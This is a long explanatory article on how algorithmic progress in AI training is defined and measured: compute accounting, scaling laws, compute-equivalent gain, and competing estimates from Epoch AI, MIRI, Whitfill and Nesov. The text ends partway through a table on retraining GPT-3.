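# Algorithmic progress in AI training: how the definition changes the measured rate, and whether generic improvements are limited

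## What does it mean for AI training to become more efficient?

Algorithmic progress in AI training is improvement in the methods developers use to train AI models, as opposed to improvement in the chips. Researchers usually measure it by how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls from year to year. They count computation in arithmetic operations, not in hours or dollars. This excludes hardware improvements, because a faster chip performs the same number of operations in less time.

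Most forecasts of AI account for how fast the compute needed for training falls, because a method that needs half the operations is about as useful to a developer as twice the chips. The speed of the fall also matters for regulation, because a law that covers only models above a certain amount of training compute covers less and less as methods improve. Published estimates vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from a 3-fold to a 60-fold fall each year.

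### Counting the operations

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. During training the network receives text in small pieces (tokens, which are words or parts of words), predicts each next token, and has its parameters nudged so that the prediction would have been a little better. The unit of cost is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. (FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar, measures the speed of a chip.)

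Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the approximation that most of the field now uses:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. To predict one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. A backward pass then calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes roughly twice as much compute, or another 4 FLOP. The formula ignores the compute used to relate each token to the ones before it, which is a small share of the total unless the passages are long compared with the width of the network.

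*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for its training. For Gopher, an older DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, while the paper reports 5.76 × 10^23. An error of 10 or 15 percent is not unusual. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 800 times Chinchilla's figure.

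Training now has two broad stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers feed a model huge amounts of varied data to give it a broad base of knowledge. Post-training then refines the model, for example through further training on selected examples or through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The report also says that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. This complicates measuring efficiency, because existing measurements mostly cover pretraining. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is explicitly limited to pretraining, and Epoch AI's survey of the estimates found none that fully captures improvements in post-training.

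### Loss, and how it falls

Compute is what a developer puts in. For what comes out, there are two kinds of yardstick.

Loss is a model's average prediction error on text. The error on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent for the right token. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

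Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a score, such as the share of exam questions that a model answers correctly. They are closer to what people want from a model. Loss has the advantage of moving smoothly, and this smoothness is what makes a formula possible. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

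L is the loss. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because even an ideal predictor can't be certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the penalty for using a network of finite size N, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text D. A and B set how large these penalties are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published plot and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366. Because the exponents are so small, a developer needs about seven times as many parameters to halve the size penalty, and nearly seven times as many tokens to halve the data penalty. For Chinchilla, the size penalty is about 0.08 and the data penalty about 0.075, giving a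 total loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible.

The decimal places in these constants are unreliable. The standard error of B is more than half the value of B. The constants are also specific to one dataset and one way of splitting text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the constants in their own earlier fit have no fundamental meaning.

### Spending a budget well

With C fixed, C = 6ND forces a trade: a network twice as large can train on only half as much text. Compute-optimal training means choosing N and D so that the loss comes out as low as possible for the budget. To find the best split, substitute D = C/6N into the scaling law and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The result is

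αA/N^α = βB/D^β

A developer should stop enlarging the network when one percent more parameters would lower the loss by the same amount as one percent more text. With the corrected constants, ten times the compute calls for about 3.3 times the parameters and 3.1 times the tokens, and the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that this ratio holds even though the published parameter counts are ambiguous by up to 15 percent.

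Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter, when the standard advice (since corrected) favored larger networks. The formula gives it a loss of 2.00, slightly worse than the 1.97 for Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues treat as having the same compute budget. Despite this small difference in loss, Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of benchmarks.

The rule of 20 only minimizes training loss for a given training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A developer who expects many users may well prefer to train a smaller network on far more text, because it is cheaper to run. Such a model uses more training compute than the method needed to reach the same loss, so a comparison that ignores this would make the method look worse than it is.

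### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose that an old training method needs 10^21 FLOP to reach a certain loss. To make this concrete with the constants above, the best use of that budget is a network of about 2.8 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, and the loss is 2.31. Now somebody finds a new method that reaches 2.31 with 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain of the new method over the old one is

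10^21 / (2.5 × 10^20) = 4

The developer can use the new method to reach the same loss with less compute, or use the full 10^21 FLOP and get a better model. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain, so in the second case it is 4 × 10^21 FLOP. If the gain is still 4 with this much compute, the loss falls to about 2.20, which the old method would need 4 × 10^21 FLOP to reach. The yearly rate for a gain over n years is the nth root of the gain. A gain of 4 over two years is a rate of 2 times a year, since 2 × 2 = 4.

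Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the term compute-equivalent gain for a slightly different problem. They wanted to compare techniques that developers add after the initial training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator or a web browser. Each technique came with results on its own benchmarks, and five points on one benchmark may mean much more than five points on another. Training compute served as the common currency. Their procedure has four steps:

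1. Train a model compute-optimally with compute C and without the technique, and record its performance.
2. Do the same with the technique, again with compute C, and record the higher performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In practice, they used published results and could often estimate only a lower bound on the gain. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may improve a model less overall than five times the training compute would, because extra compute tends to help with everything, while a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. Their most extreme case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. Its gain was more than 3,900 at following instructions, but it showed no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

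Forecasters like effective compute because it combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms in one number. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the three and estimates that effective compute grows about 10 times a year. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the accuracy of the algorithmic factor.

### AlexNet, 2012 to 2019

The measure goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI. They objected that the field reported progress as new records in accuracy, which ignore the compute used and are hard to interpret. For example, going from 89 to 94 percent accuracy and going from 94.99 to 99.99 percent are both gains of five points, but the first removes a little under half of the errors and the second removes nearly all of them.

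Hernandez and Brown held performance fixed and measured the compute needed to reach it. Their baseline was AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1 percent of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from public code, until each one matched that figure. They calculated the compute used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the dataset and the number of passes through it.

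The compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, from 3.1 to 0.069 teraflop/s-days in the units of OpenAI's accompanying post, or from about 2.7 × 10^17 to 6 × 10^15 FLOP. It halved every 16 months, which is a reduction of about 1.7-fold per year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement in hardware over the same years. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass.

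Hernandez and Brown also gave an early definition of effective compute, as the compute that developers would have needed to match current systems by scaling up the methods of 2012. By their estimate, effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, because the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency improved 25-fold. OpenAI's post compares this adjustment for efficiency to adjusting dollars for inflation. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper speculative.

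The 44-fold estimate is less certain than it looks. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the data, but it had already reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62. Had its creators stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. When they made the later networks' learning steps shrink more smoothly, measured efficiency often rose by a factor of 2 to 4, with hardly any change in final accuracy. Their method also leaves out AlexNet's own contribution, because no earlier system had reached its accuracy. They thought this was the biggest omission and that 44 was probably too low.

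The rate differed for other tasks. The compute needed fell 61-fold in three years for machine translation and 8-fold in one year for the game of Go. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a later estimate for ImageNet, from 2022, in which the compute halves every 9 months, with a confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Researchers have since largely moved on to language models, but they still fix a capability and measure how the compute needed to reach it falls.

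### What the definition leaves open

Anyone who wants to repeat the exercise has to settle several things that "the compute needed for a given capability" does not settle.

The measured rate of progress depends on the performance measure, the threshold and the dataset. In the blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, the researcher Anson Ho points out that perplexity has improved fairly steadily, while the length of text that models can take in grew slowly until around 2022 and then rose sharply, so the two measures give very different histories. On ImageNet, the estimated halving time can differ by a factor of ten depending on the accuracy threshold. The dataset matters too, because a loss on newspaper text and a loss on Wikipedia are different quantities, and because the old and new methods may have trained on different data.

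The worked example used a single gain of 4, on the unstated assumption that it would hold at a larger budget. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A researcher who reports a single gain has therefore picked one compute scale, whether or not they say so.

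Any gain is also measured against a baseline, which might be last year's method or one from 2012, and might or might not be carefully tuned. Ho notes that even with both methods fixed, one can ask either how much more compute 2020 methods need to match the performance of 2024 methods, or how much less compute 2024 methods need to match the performance of 2020 methods. People tend to treat the two answers as the same number, but they can differ.

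Studies differ on what they count as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues include the design of the network, the procedure that updates the parameters, and the split of compute between parameters and data. Hernandez and Brown left out gains from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping chips busier. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" and counts better training data as part of it.

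## How are historical rates estimated, and why do they disagree?

Hernandez and Brown retrained old and new image classifiers and compared them directly. Nobody has done this at the scale of today's largest language models, where a single training run is very expensive. Researchers instead infer the rate from models that developers have already published. For each model they need a release date, an estimate of training compute and some measure of capability, as Epoch AI explains in its survey of the estimates. Newer models usually use both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from each.

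Researchers estimate historical rates in two main ways. Some fit a scaling law in which a parameter or a token contributes more to performance each year. Others pick a level of capability and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it.

### Adding the date to a scaling law

*Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used the first approach on more than a hundred image classifiers to get the nine-month halving time for ImageNet. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require choosing a performance threshold, because the formula uses all the models at once and gives a single rate.

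Ho and colleagues applied it to language models. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and replaced the parameters N and tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates α′ and β′ measure how quickly methods improve at using parameters and data. Substituting these into the scaling law gives

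L = E + (A/N^α) × exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

where α_year = α × α′ and β_year = β × β′. The fit estimates α, β, α_year and β_year from the data, and division then gives α′ and β′. Because compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate α′ + β′, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(α′ + β′) years.

For example, the published coefficients for parameters are α_year = 0.004 and α = 0.068, so α′ is about 0.06. For data, β_year is 0.036 and β is 0.040, so β′ is 0.90. The sum is 0.96, which means that the compute needed falls by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year and halves every 8.7 months, close to the paper's median estimate of 8.4 months. Only the combined rate is reasonably stable. Neither yearly coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero, and when one comes out higher, the other comes out lower, so these values don't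 show that nearly all the progress was in the use of data.

Ho and colleagues took their data from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations they ran themselves. The models had scores on WikiText-103 or WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, or on Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. Of more than 400 models, 231 had all the necessary information. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, testing each one by leaving out a model, fitting the formula to the rest, and predicting the missing model's loss. Their preferred version has no irreducible loss term, because they couldn't estimate it well from the data. It accounts for about 91 percent of the variation in the held-out losses. Versions in which the scaling exponents change over time did almost as well, so it's unclear from the data whether the gains depend on scale.

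The preprint's halving time of 8.4 months has a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. In the version Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, the preferred fit gives 6.1 months, with a 90 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the different versions of the formula gives 7.5 months, with a much wider interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, or a factor of roughly 1.4 to 130 a year. Ho and colleagues are skeptical of the fastest rates in these intervals. The usual summary, "about every eight months", corresponds to a factor of 2.83 a year.

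### The 22,000-fold total

Ho and colleagues also calculated that progress in pretraining methods between 2014 and 2023 was worth about as much as 22,000 times more compute. A yearly rate based on this total must be calculated over nine years, not eleven. Although the data begin in 2012, the total starts in 2014, the year of the earliest model with known training compute.

A 22,000-fold gain over nine years averages 3.04 times a year, which corresponds to halving every 7.5 months, the pooled figure in the published version. At 2.83 times a year, the same gain takes about 9.6 years. Over eleven years, it would average only 2.5 times a year, while a rate of 2.83 would produce a 93,000-fold gain. The paper's figures for physical compute are similarly loose. They give a doubling every six months and total growth of about a million-fold, which would take ten years at that rate.

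The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, had a compute-equivalent gain of about 7.2 over earlier designs, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is a fifth of the total gain of 22,000, or nearly two years of progress. Even so, Ho and colleagues attribute only 5 to 40 percent of the improvement in performance to algorithms, and the rest to larger models and datasets.

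The total is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000, in their data. They point out that this isn't surprising, since early researchers were unlikely to train models on enormous amounts of compute. The total therefore depends on the assumption that a gain measured at one scale holds at others. Gundlach and colleagues have since run experiments to try to account for the total.

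### Following the cheapest model

The second approach needs much less mathematics. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies it to models from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.) The analysis takes estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages the results of widely used benchmarks. It then proceeds as follows:

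1. Choose a threshold on the index.
2. Find the first model that reached it, then every later model that reached it with less compute than any model before.
3. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date for these models and fit a straight line.
4. Repeat for other thresholds and combine the slopes.

The estimate depends heavily on how the slopes are combined. The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or a 16-fold fall in compute. An average using weights the author chose by judgment is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly 60-fold. Taking other research into account, the author forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

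These scores include improvements from post-training, which Ho and colleagues deliberately left out. But the compute estimates mostly cover pretraining. If a developer uses more compute on post-training and the model improves, this method counts the improvement but not all of the compute that produced it.

### Using families of models

Two other studies try to measure the effect of compute separately by using families of models, which a developer trains in several sizes with nearly the same methods and data. Differences in capability within a family should come mostly from compute.

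*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first puts models on a common scale, because benchmarks go out of date quickly and many models have no benchmark in common. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

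They then assumed that

capability = k × ln F + b

Here F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimates of k within three generations of Meta's Llama models averaged 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b can be calculated for every model. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

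Small errors in k matter a lot, because the formula divides by k inside an exponential. If b rises by 0.3 a year, Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives 4.5-fold and Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 12-fold. When the team also recalculated b for each generation, the results were 5-fold for the first Llama, 4-fold for Llama 2 and 20-fold for Llama 3.1. The intervals together run from 1 to 50. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

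Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of capability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon: how long a software task takes a human if the model succeeds at such tasks half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a 1 percent increase in compute went with an increase of about 0.45 percent in the time horizon. The growth rate of methods is then

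(growth rate of the time horizon / 0.45) − growth rate of compute

Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months and training compute grows 4-fold a year. In natural logarithms, these rates are 1.19 and 1.39 a year. Dividing 1.19 by 0.45 and subtracting 1.39 leaves about 1.25, or 3.5-fold a year. The paper's estimate, from all the non-Chinese models with the necessary data, is 1.265, also about 3.5-fold, though Epoch AI's survey lists it as 3-fold. The 95 percent interval is 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues urge caution about generalizing from two families.

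### The estimates side by side

Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 paper and the Rosetta Stone paper, gave a personal best guess of 10-fold a year in Epoch AI's 2026 survey, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. The guess covers all training, including post-training, and Ho warned that it might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | Data and period | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
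|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 preprint | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with dates | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, published version, pooled fits | Same | Scaling law with dates | 3-fold | 1.4–130 (95% interval) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | Slope within Llama families | 6-fold | 1–50 (across families) |
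| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct observation | Same | Least compute at a fixed capability | 10-fold | 2–400 (across capability levels) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, least squares | Same | Compute and date fitted together | 20-fold | 7–40 (95% interval) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons, 2019–2025 | Slope within two families | 3.5-fold | 1.9–37 (95% interval) |
| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025 | Least compute at a fixed capability | 16- to 60-fold | 2–200 (80% interval around a forecast of 20) |
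| Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's survey | The estimates above and others | Judgment | 10-fold | 2–50 (80% interval) |

The ranges measure different things. A confidence interval covers the statistical error of a fit, assuming that the formula is right. The 2-to-400 range is the spread between capability levels. The 80 percent intervals express one person's uncertainty, including doubts about the methods. Epoch AI's survey gives another interval for the 2024 paper, 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data.

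The estimates also cover different periods, so some of the disagreement could be real acceleration. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress at several dates between 2016 and 2020 and found no strong evidence of one, although their data could only have revealed a large change. In the Rosetta Stone data, the yearly rise in the best models' capability almost doubled around April 2024. However, when Ho, Denain and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data without any acceleration, it wrongly detected acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. Faster growth in capability could also come from more compute.

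### Thresholds, thin data and tuning to the test

The choice of threshold has a large effect even within one study. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tracked the compute needed to match three older models. It halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM (a 1.7-fold reduction a year), every 6.9 months for Gopher (3.3-fold) and every 5.9 months for GPT-2 (4.1-fold). This sensitivity was one reason they preferred the scaling law, which avoids the choice by averaging over thresholds but assumes a formula that may be wrong.

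The more recent data vary much more. Ho, Denain and colleagues repeated the exercise in overlapping 0.3-unit bands of capability. The compute needed fell 3-fold a year in the band from 0.9 to 1.2, and 400-fold a year in the band from 1.2 to 1.5. This gap is probably due to each line being fitted to very few points, since methods are unlikely to have improved at such different speeds for models of such similar ability. The team required only three models to fit a line, and considered the method quite unreliable.

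Comparing two models released close together can produce absurdly high rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about 5 times less compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a 5^12-fold reduction, or more than 200 million-fold. In MIRI's data, the line for a score of 45 has a slope of about 30,000-fold a year. It starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute. Without Grok 3, the slope is still more than 3,000-fold a year, so that model explains only part of the steepness. With lines like these in the sample, the median slope of 16-fold a year is a better summary than the average of 60-fold.

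Benchmarks introduce a different error. If developers tune their models to popular tests, scores rise faster than general ability, and newer models look more efficient than they are. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which a major developer had reported results with benchmarks on which none had. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, which was not a statistically significant difference. With k at 0.168, though, 0.12 units is equivalent to doubling the training compute. If only the newest models benefited from tuning, a difference of that size would noticeably inflate a rate measured over a year or two, but it could not turn 3-fold into 60-fold. Anson Ho thinks tuning should make people slightly more skeptical of the fast estimates.

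### Whitfill's objection

A more basic problem is that compute and methods improve together, so their effects are hard to separate. When Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from all the models in the Rosetta Stone data at once, ignoring dates, they attributed some of the improvement in methods to compute and got a yearly rate of only 2.7- to 3.5-fold. When they fitted compute and date together, the rate was 20-fold.

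Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the 2024 scaling law has a related flaw. It treats the quality of methods as a function of the date alone, as if every laboratory in a given year were equally good. Suppose instead that some laboratories are ahead. To keep the algebra short, Whitfill looks only at data and ignores the other terms:

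ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

The new term, ε, is how much better a laboratory's methods are than the average for that year. Nobody observes ε, so the fit leaves it out. This doesn't bias the estimates if ε is unrelated to the amount of data D, but laboratories choose D knowing how good their methods are.

The bias can go either way. Well-funded laboratories may have both more data and better methods. The fit then attributes too much of their performance to data, so β comes out too high and the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, comes out too low. But a laboratory with excellent methods may need less data to beat its competitors, in which case β comes out too low and the fit overstates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper and a true growth rate of 45 percent a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and quality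 produced an estimate of 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93 percent. These numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

There is some evidence that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress. They estimated β at 0.04, while experiments that hold methods fixed put it at about 0.37. If the experimental value is right, their growth rate is about nine times too high. This factor applies to the growth rate, not the yearly multiple. A halving time of 8.4 months is a growth rate of 0.99 a year, and a ninth of that is 0.11, so the compute needed would fall by a factor of only 1.1 a year.

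Whitfill describes this as a first-pass argument, and there are other explanations for the low exponent. Ho and colleagues originally suggested that it reflects the range of their data. About 80 percent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and in much of that range the scaling laws of Kaplan and of Hoffmann have similar slopes despite their different exponents. The lack of an irreducible loss term in the formula probably matters too. Under the corrected Hoffmann law, 1 percent more text lowers the total loss of a compute-optimal 10^21 FLOP model by only about 0.04 percent, because most of the loss is irreducible. A formula without that term will therefore tend to produce a small exponent even if there is no selection. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding the term hardly changed their exponents, but they also say they could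 not estimate the term well from their data.

In Epoch AI's survey, Anson Ho conceded that the objection could be devastating for the 2024 estimate. Ho still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different approaches give similar rates and because it fits individual cases. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute. Comparing the two using the trend for other GPT models suggests progress of 2- to 5-fold a year.

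Agreement between the approaches is weaker evidence because the three recent studies all rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The two that use model families, one of which Whitfill co-wrote, better address Whitfill's objection. They measure the effect of compute where methods hardly vary, so better laboratories can't distort the measured effect, and they still find progress of 3.5-fold and 6-fold. However, they depend on a handful of families from two developers. Whitfill would prefer experiments that assign compute or methods at random.

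### Catching up and moving the frontier

The fastest estimates measure catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some earlier model already had. But forecasters of the most advanced systems usually want to know how much the capability of the best models rises because of better methods. Measuring that directly would require scaling up last year's methods until they matched this year's best model, which hardly anyone has a reason to do.

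Catch-up can be fast even when the best methods do not improve. Suppose a laboratory is the first to reach some capability, using 10^26 FLOP and methods 5 times less efficient than the best available. A month later, a competitor using the best methods reaches the same capability with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The least compute used to reach it has fallen 5-fold, although the best methods have not changed. Distillation also helps later laboratories, which can train on the outputs of a model that already has the capability. And because the method keeps only the model trained with the least compute at each step, any model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated is likely to be kept.

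Progress at the frontier could also be faster than catch-up. If old methods gain very little from extra compute at large scales, they might need an enormous amount of it to match the newest models.

The Rosetta Stone results allow a rough check on whether methods at the frontier could be improving 60-fold a year. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. With k at 0.168, that requires effective compute to grow by exp(0.55/0.168), or about 26-fold. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows 4 to 5 times a year, which leaves 5- to 7-fold for better methods. If methods had contributed 60-fold, capability should have risen by about 0.9 units a year. Even with the lowest k of the three Llama generations, 0.12, methods would account for only 20- to 25-fold. The check depends on k, which is uncertain, but it suggests that 60-fold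 a year is too fast for the frontier, even if it is right for catch-up.

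## Why would a strict definition show little progress and little room for more?

The studies behind these estimates compare models that differ in their design, their training text, and how well their developers divided the compute. Vladimir Nesov, an online commentator on AI training, argues that a comparison of training methods alone would show very little progress. He thinks the transformer designs standard in late 2023 needed only 5 or 6 times less compute than that of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in early 2020, and he expects few further gains of this kind. If he is right, a developer with little compute can't count on better methods to make up for the shortage.

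### Comparing whole curves

Nesov set out his definition in reply to a forum post about the cost of retraining GPT-3. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Choose one dataset of ordinary text, so large that no training run will use it up.
2. Choose a target loss.
3. Take one training method and find the cheapest way to reach the target with it. This means adjusting the number of parameters, the shape of the network, the amount of data and the sparsity (the share of parameters that the network leaves idle for each piece of text).
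4. Repeat this for several targets and plot compute against loss.
5. Do the same for the other method. At each loss, the ratio between the two curves is the compute-equivalent gain.

The procedure excludes gains from better data, because both methods train on the same text. It also excludes gains from a better split of compute between parameters and data, because each method gets its own best split. Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher therefore doesn't count. Nesov regards compute-optimal training as careful methodology, which a researcher can apply to a method from any year.

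He concludes that there has been hardly any algorithmic progress in this sense. In his account, earlier researchers used small, carefully prepared datasets and small models, and stopped training when the loss seemed to level off. Later researchers collected more text and kept training. Their models were much better, but mostly because people had become willing and able to run larger experiments. He thinks Composer, a public collection of training speed-ups from the company MosaicML, already contains most of the easy gains.

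The work on AlexNet gives some support for this. AlexNet was trained for longer than necessary, which raised the measured gain from 30-fold to 44-fold. Nesov's procedure would use the version of AlexNet that needs the least compute to train as the baseline, instead of the one its creators trained.

Newer comparisons can go wrong in a similar way. Toward the end of a training run, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. This improves the loss. Nesov complains that many researchers compare models before this stage. During the development of OLMo 2, an open language model, an apparent twofold gain disappeared once the developers lowered the learning rate.

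The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also partly fit Nesov's account. According to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the innovations the group tested gave small gains, totaling less than 10-fold. Most of the past decade's gain in pretraining efficiency came from a few innovations that help more as compute grows, so what looks like algorithmic progress may result from larger training runs. But these innovations would still count under Nesov's definition, because they would produce two curves that move further apart as the loss falls.

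### Where the 5 or 6 comes from

Nesov's number comes from *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), which introduced an alternative to the transformer. For comparison, Gu and Dao also trained two kinds of transformer. One followed the design of GPT-3. The other, which they called Transformer++, had the improvements that later models such as Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA had made standard: a different way of encoding token order, a different function inside each layer, simpler normalization, and a peak learning rate five times higher. The models had 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and all of them trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

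This is close to Nesov's procedure because it uses one dataset, several model sizes and nearly optimal amounts of data. Gu and Dao published the curves but didn't state the gain between the two transformers. Nesov estimated it from the plot as about 6 in the first exchange and about 5 in 2025.

The yearly rate depends on the starting date. In 2025 Nesov spread the gain over the six years since the original transformer of 2017, which gives about 1.3 times a year. But the weaker model in the plot follows the design of GPT-3, not the 2017 transformer. A gain of 5 or 6 times over the nearly four years from early 2020 to late 2023 is 1.5 to 1.6 times a year, which is still only about half of the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues found.

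Gu and Dao also didn't tune the older design as carefully as Nesov's procedure requires. The older design kept GPT-3's learning rate, while Transformer++ got a higher one. One supposed improvement in the newer recipe was an optimizer setting that OpenAI had already used for GPT-3 but that the baseline lacked. When Gu and Dao applied the newer recipe to another design, Hyena, without changing the design, the loss improved a lot. So part of the 5 or 6 probably comes from tuning, and a properly tuned baseline might reduce the gain further. It is hard to tell how much further, because some of the design changes may allow the higher learning rate.

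The largest of these models used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has much the same design as Transformer++, used about 4 × 10^25, or 200,000 times more. Nobody has published the same comparison near that scale.

Neither transformer was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters on each piece of text. Nesov guesses that switching to this design would add about another factor of 2, though he knew of no paper that showed it clearly. He estimates the total gain since the original transformer at a factor of 5 to 20, and he calls the upper end speculation.

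### Retraining GPT-3 four years later

The post that Nesov was answering came to a much larger number. Its author asked how much less it would take OpenAI to train a model as good as GPT-3 about four years after the original, which had used 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The author listed six improvements, gave each a probability distribution based on published results and some guesswork, and multiplied samples from the distributions. Multiplying the medians instead gives a good idea of how the total builds up:

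| Improvement | Median gain | Cumulative gain | Yearly rate over four years | Counts for Nesov? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved transformer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | Yes |
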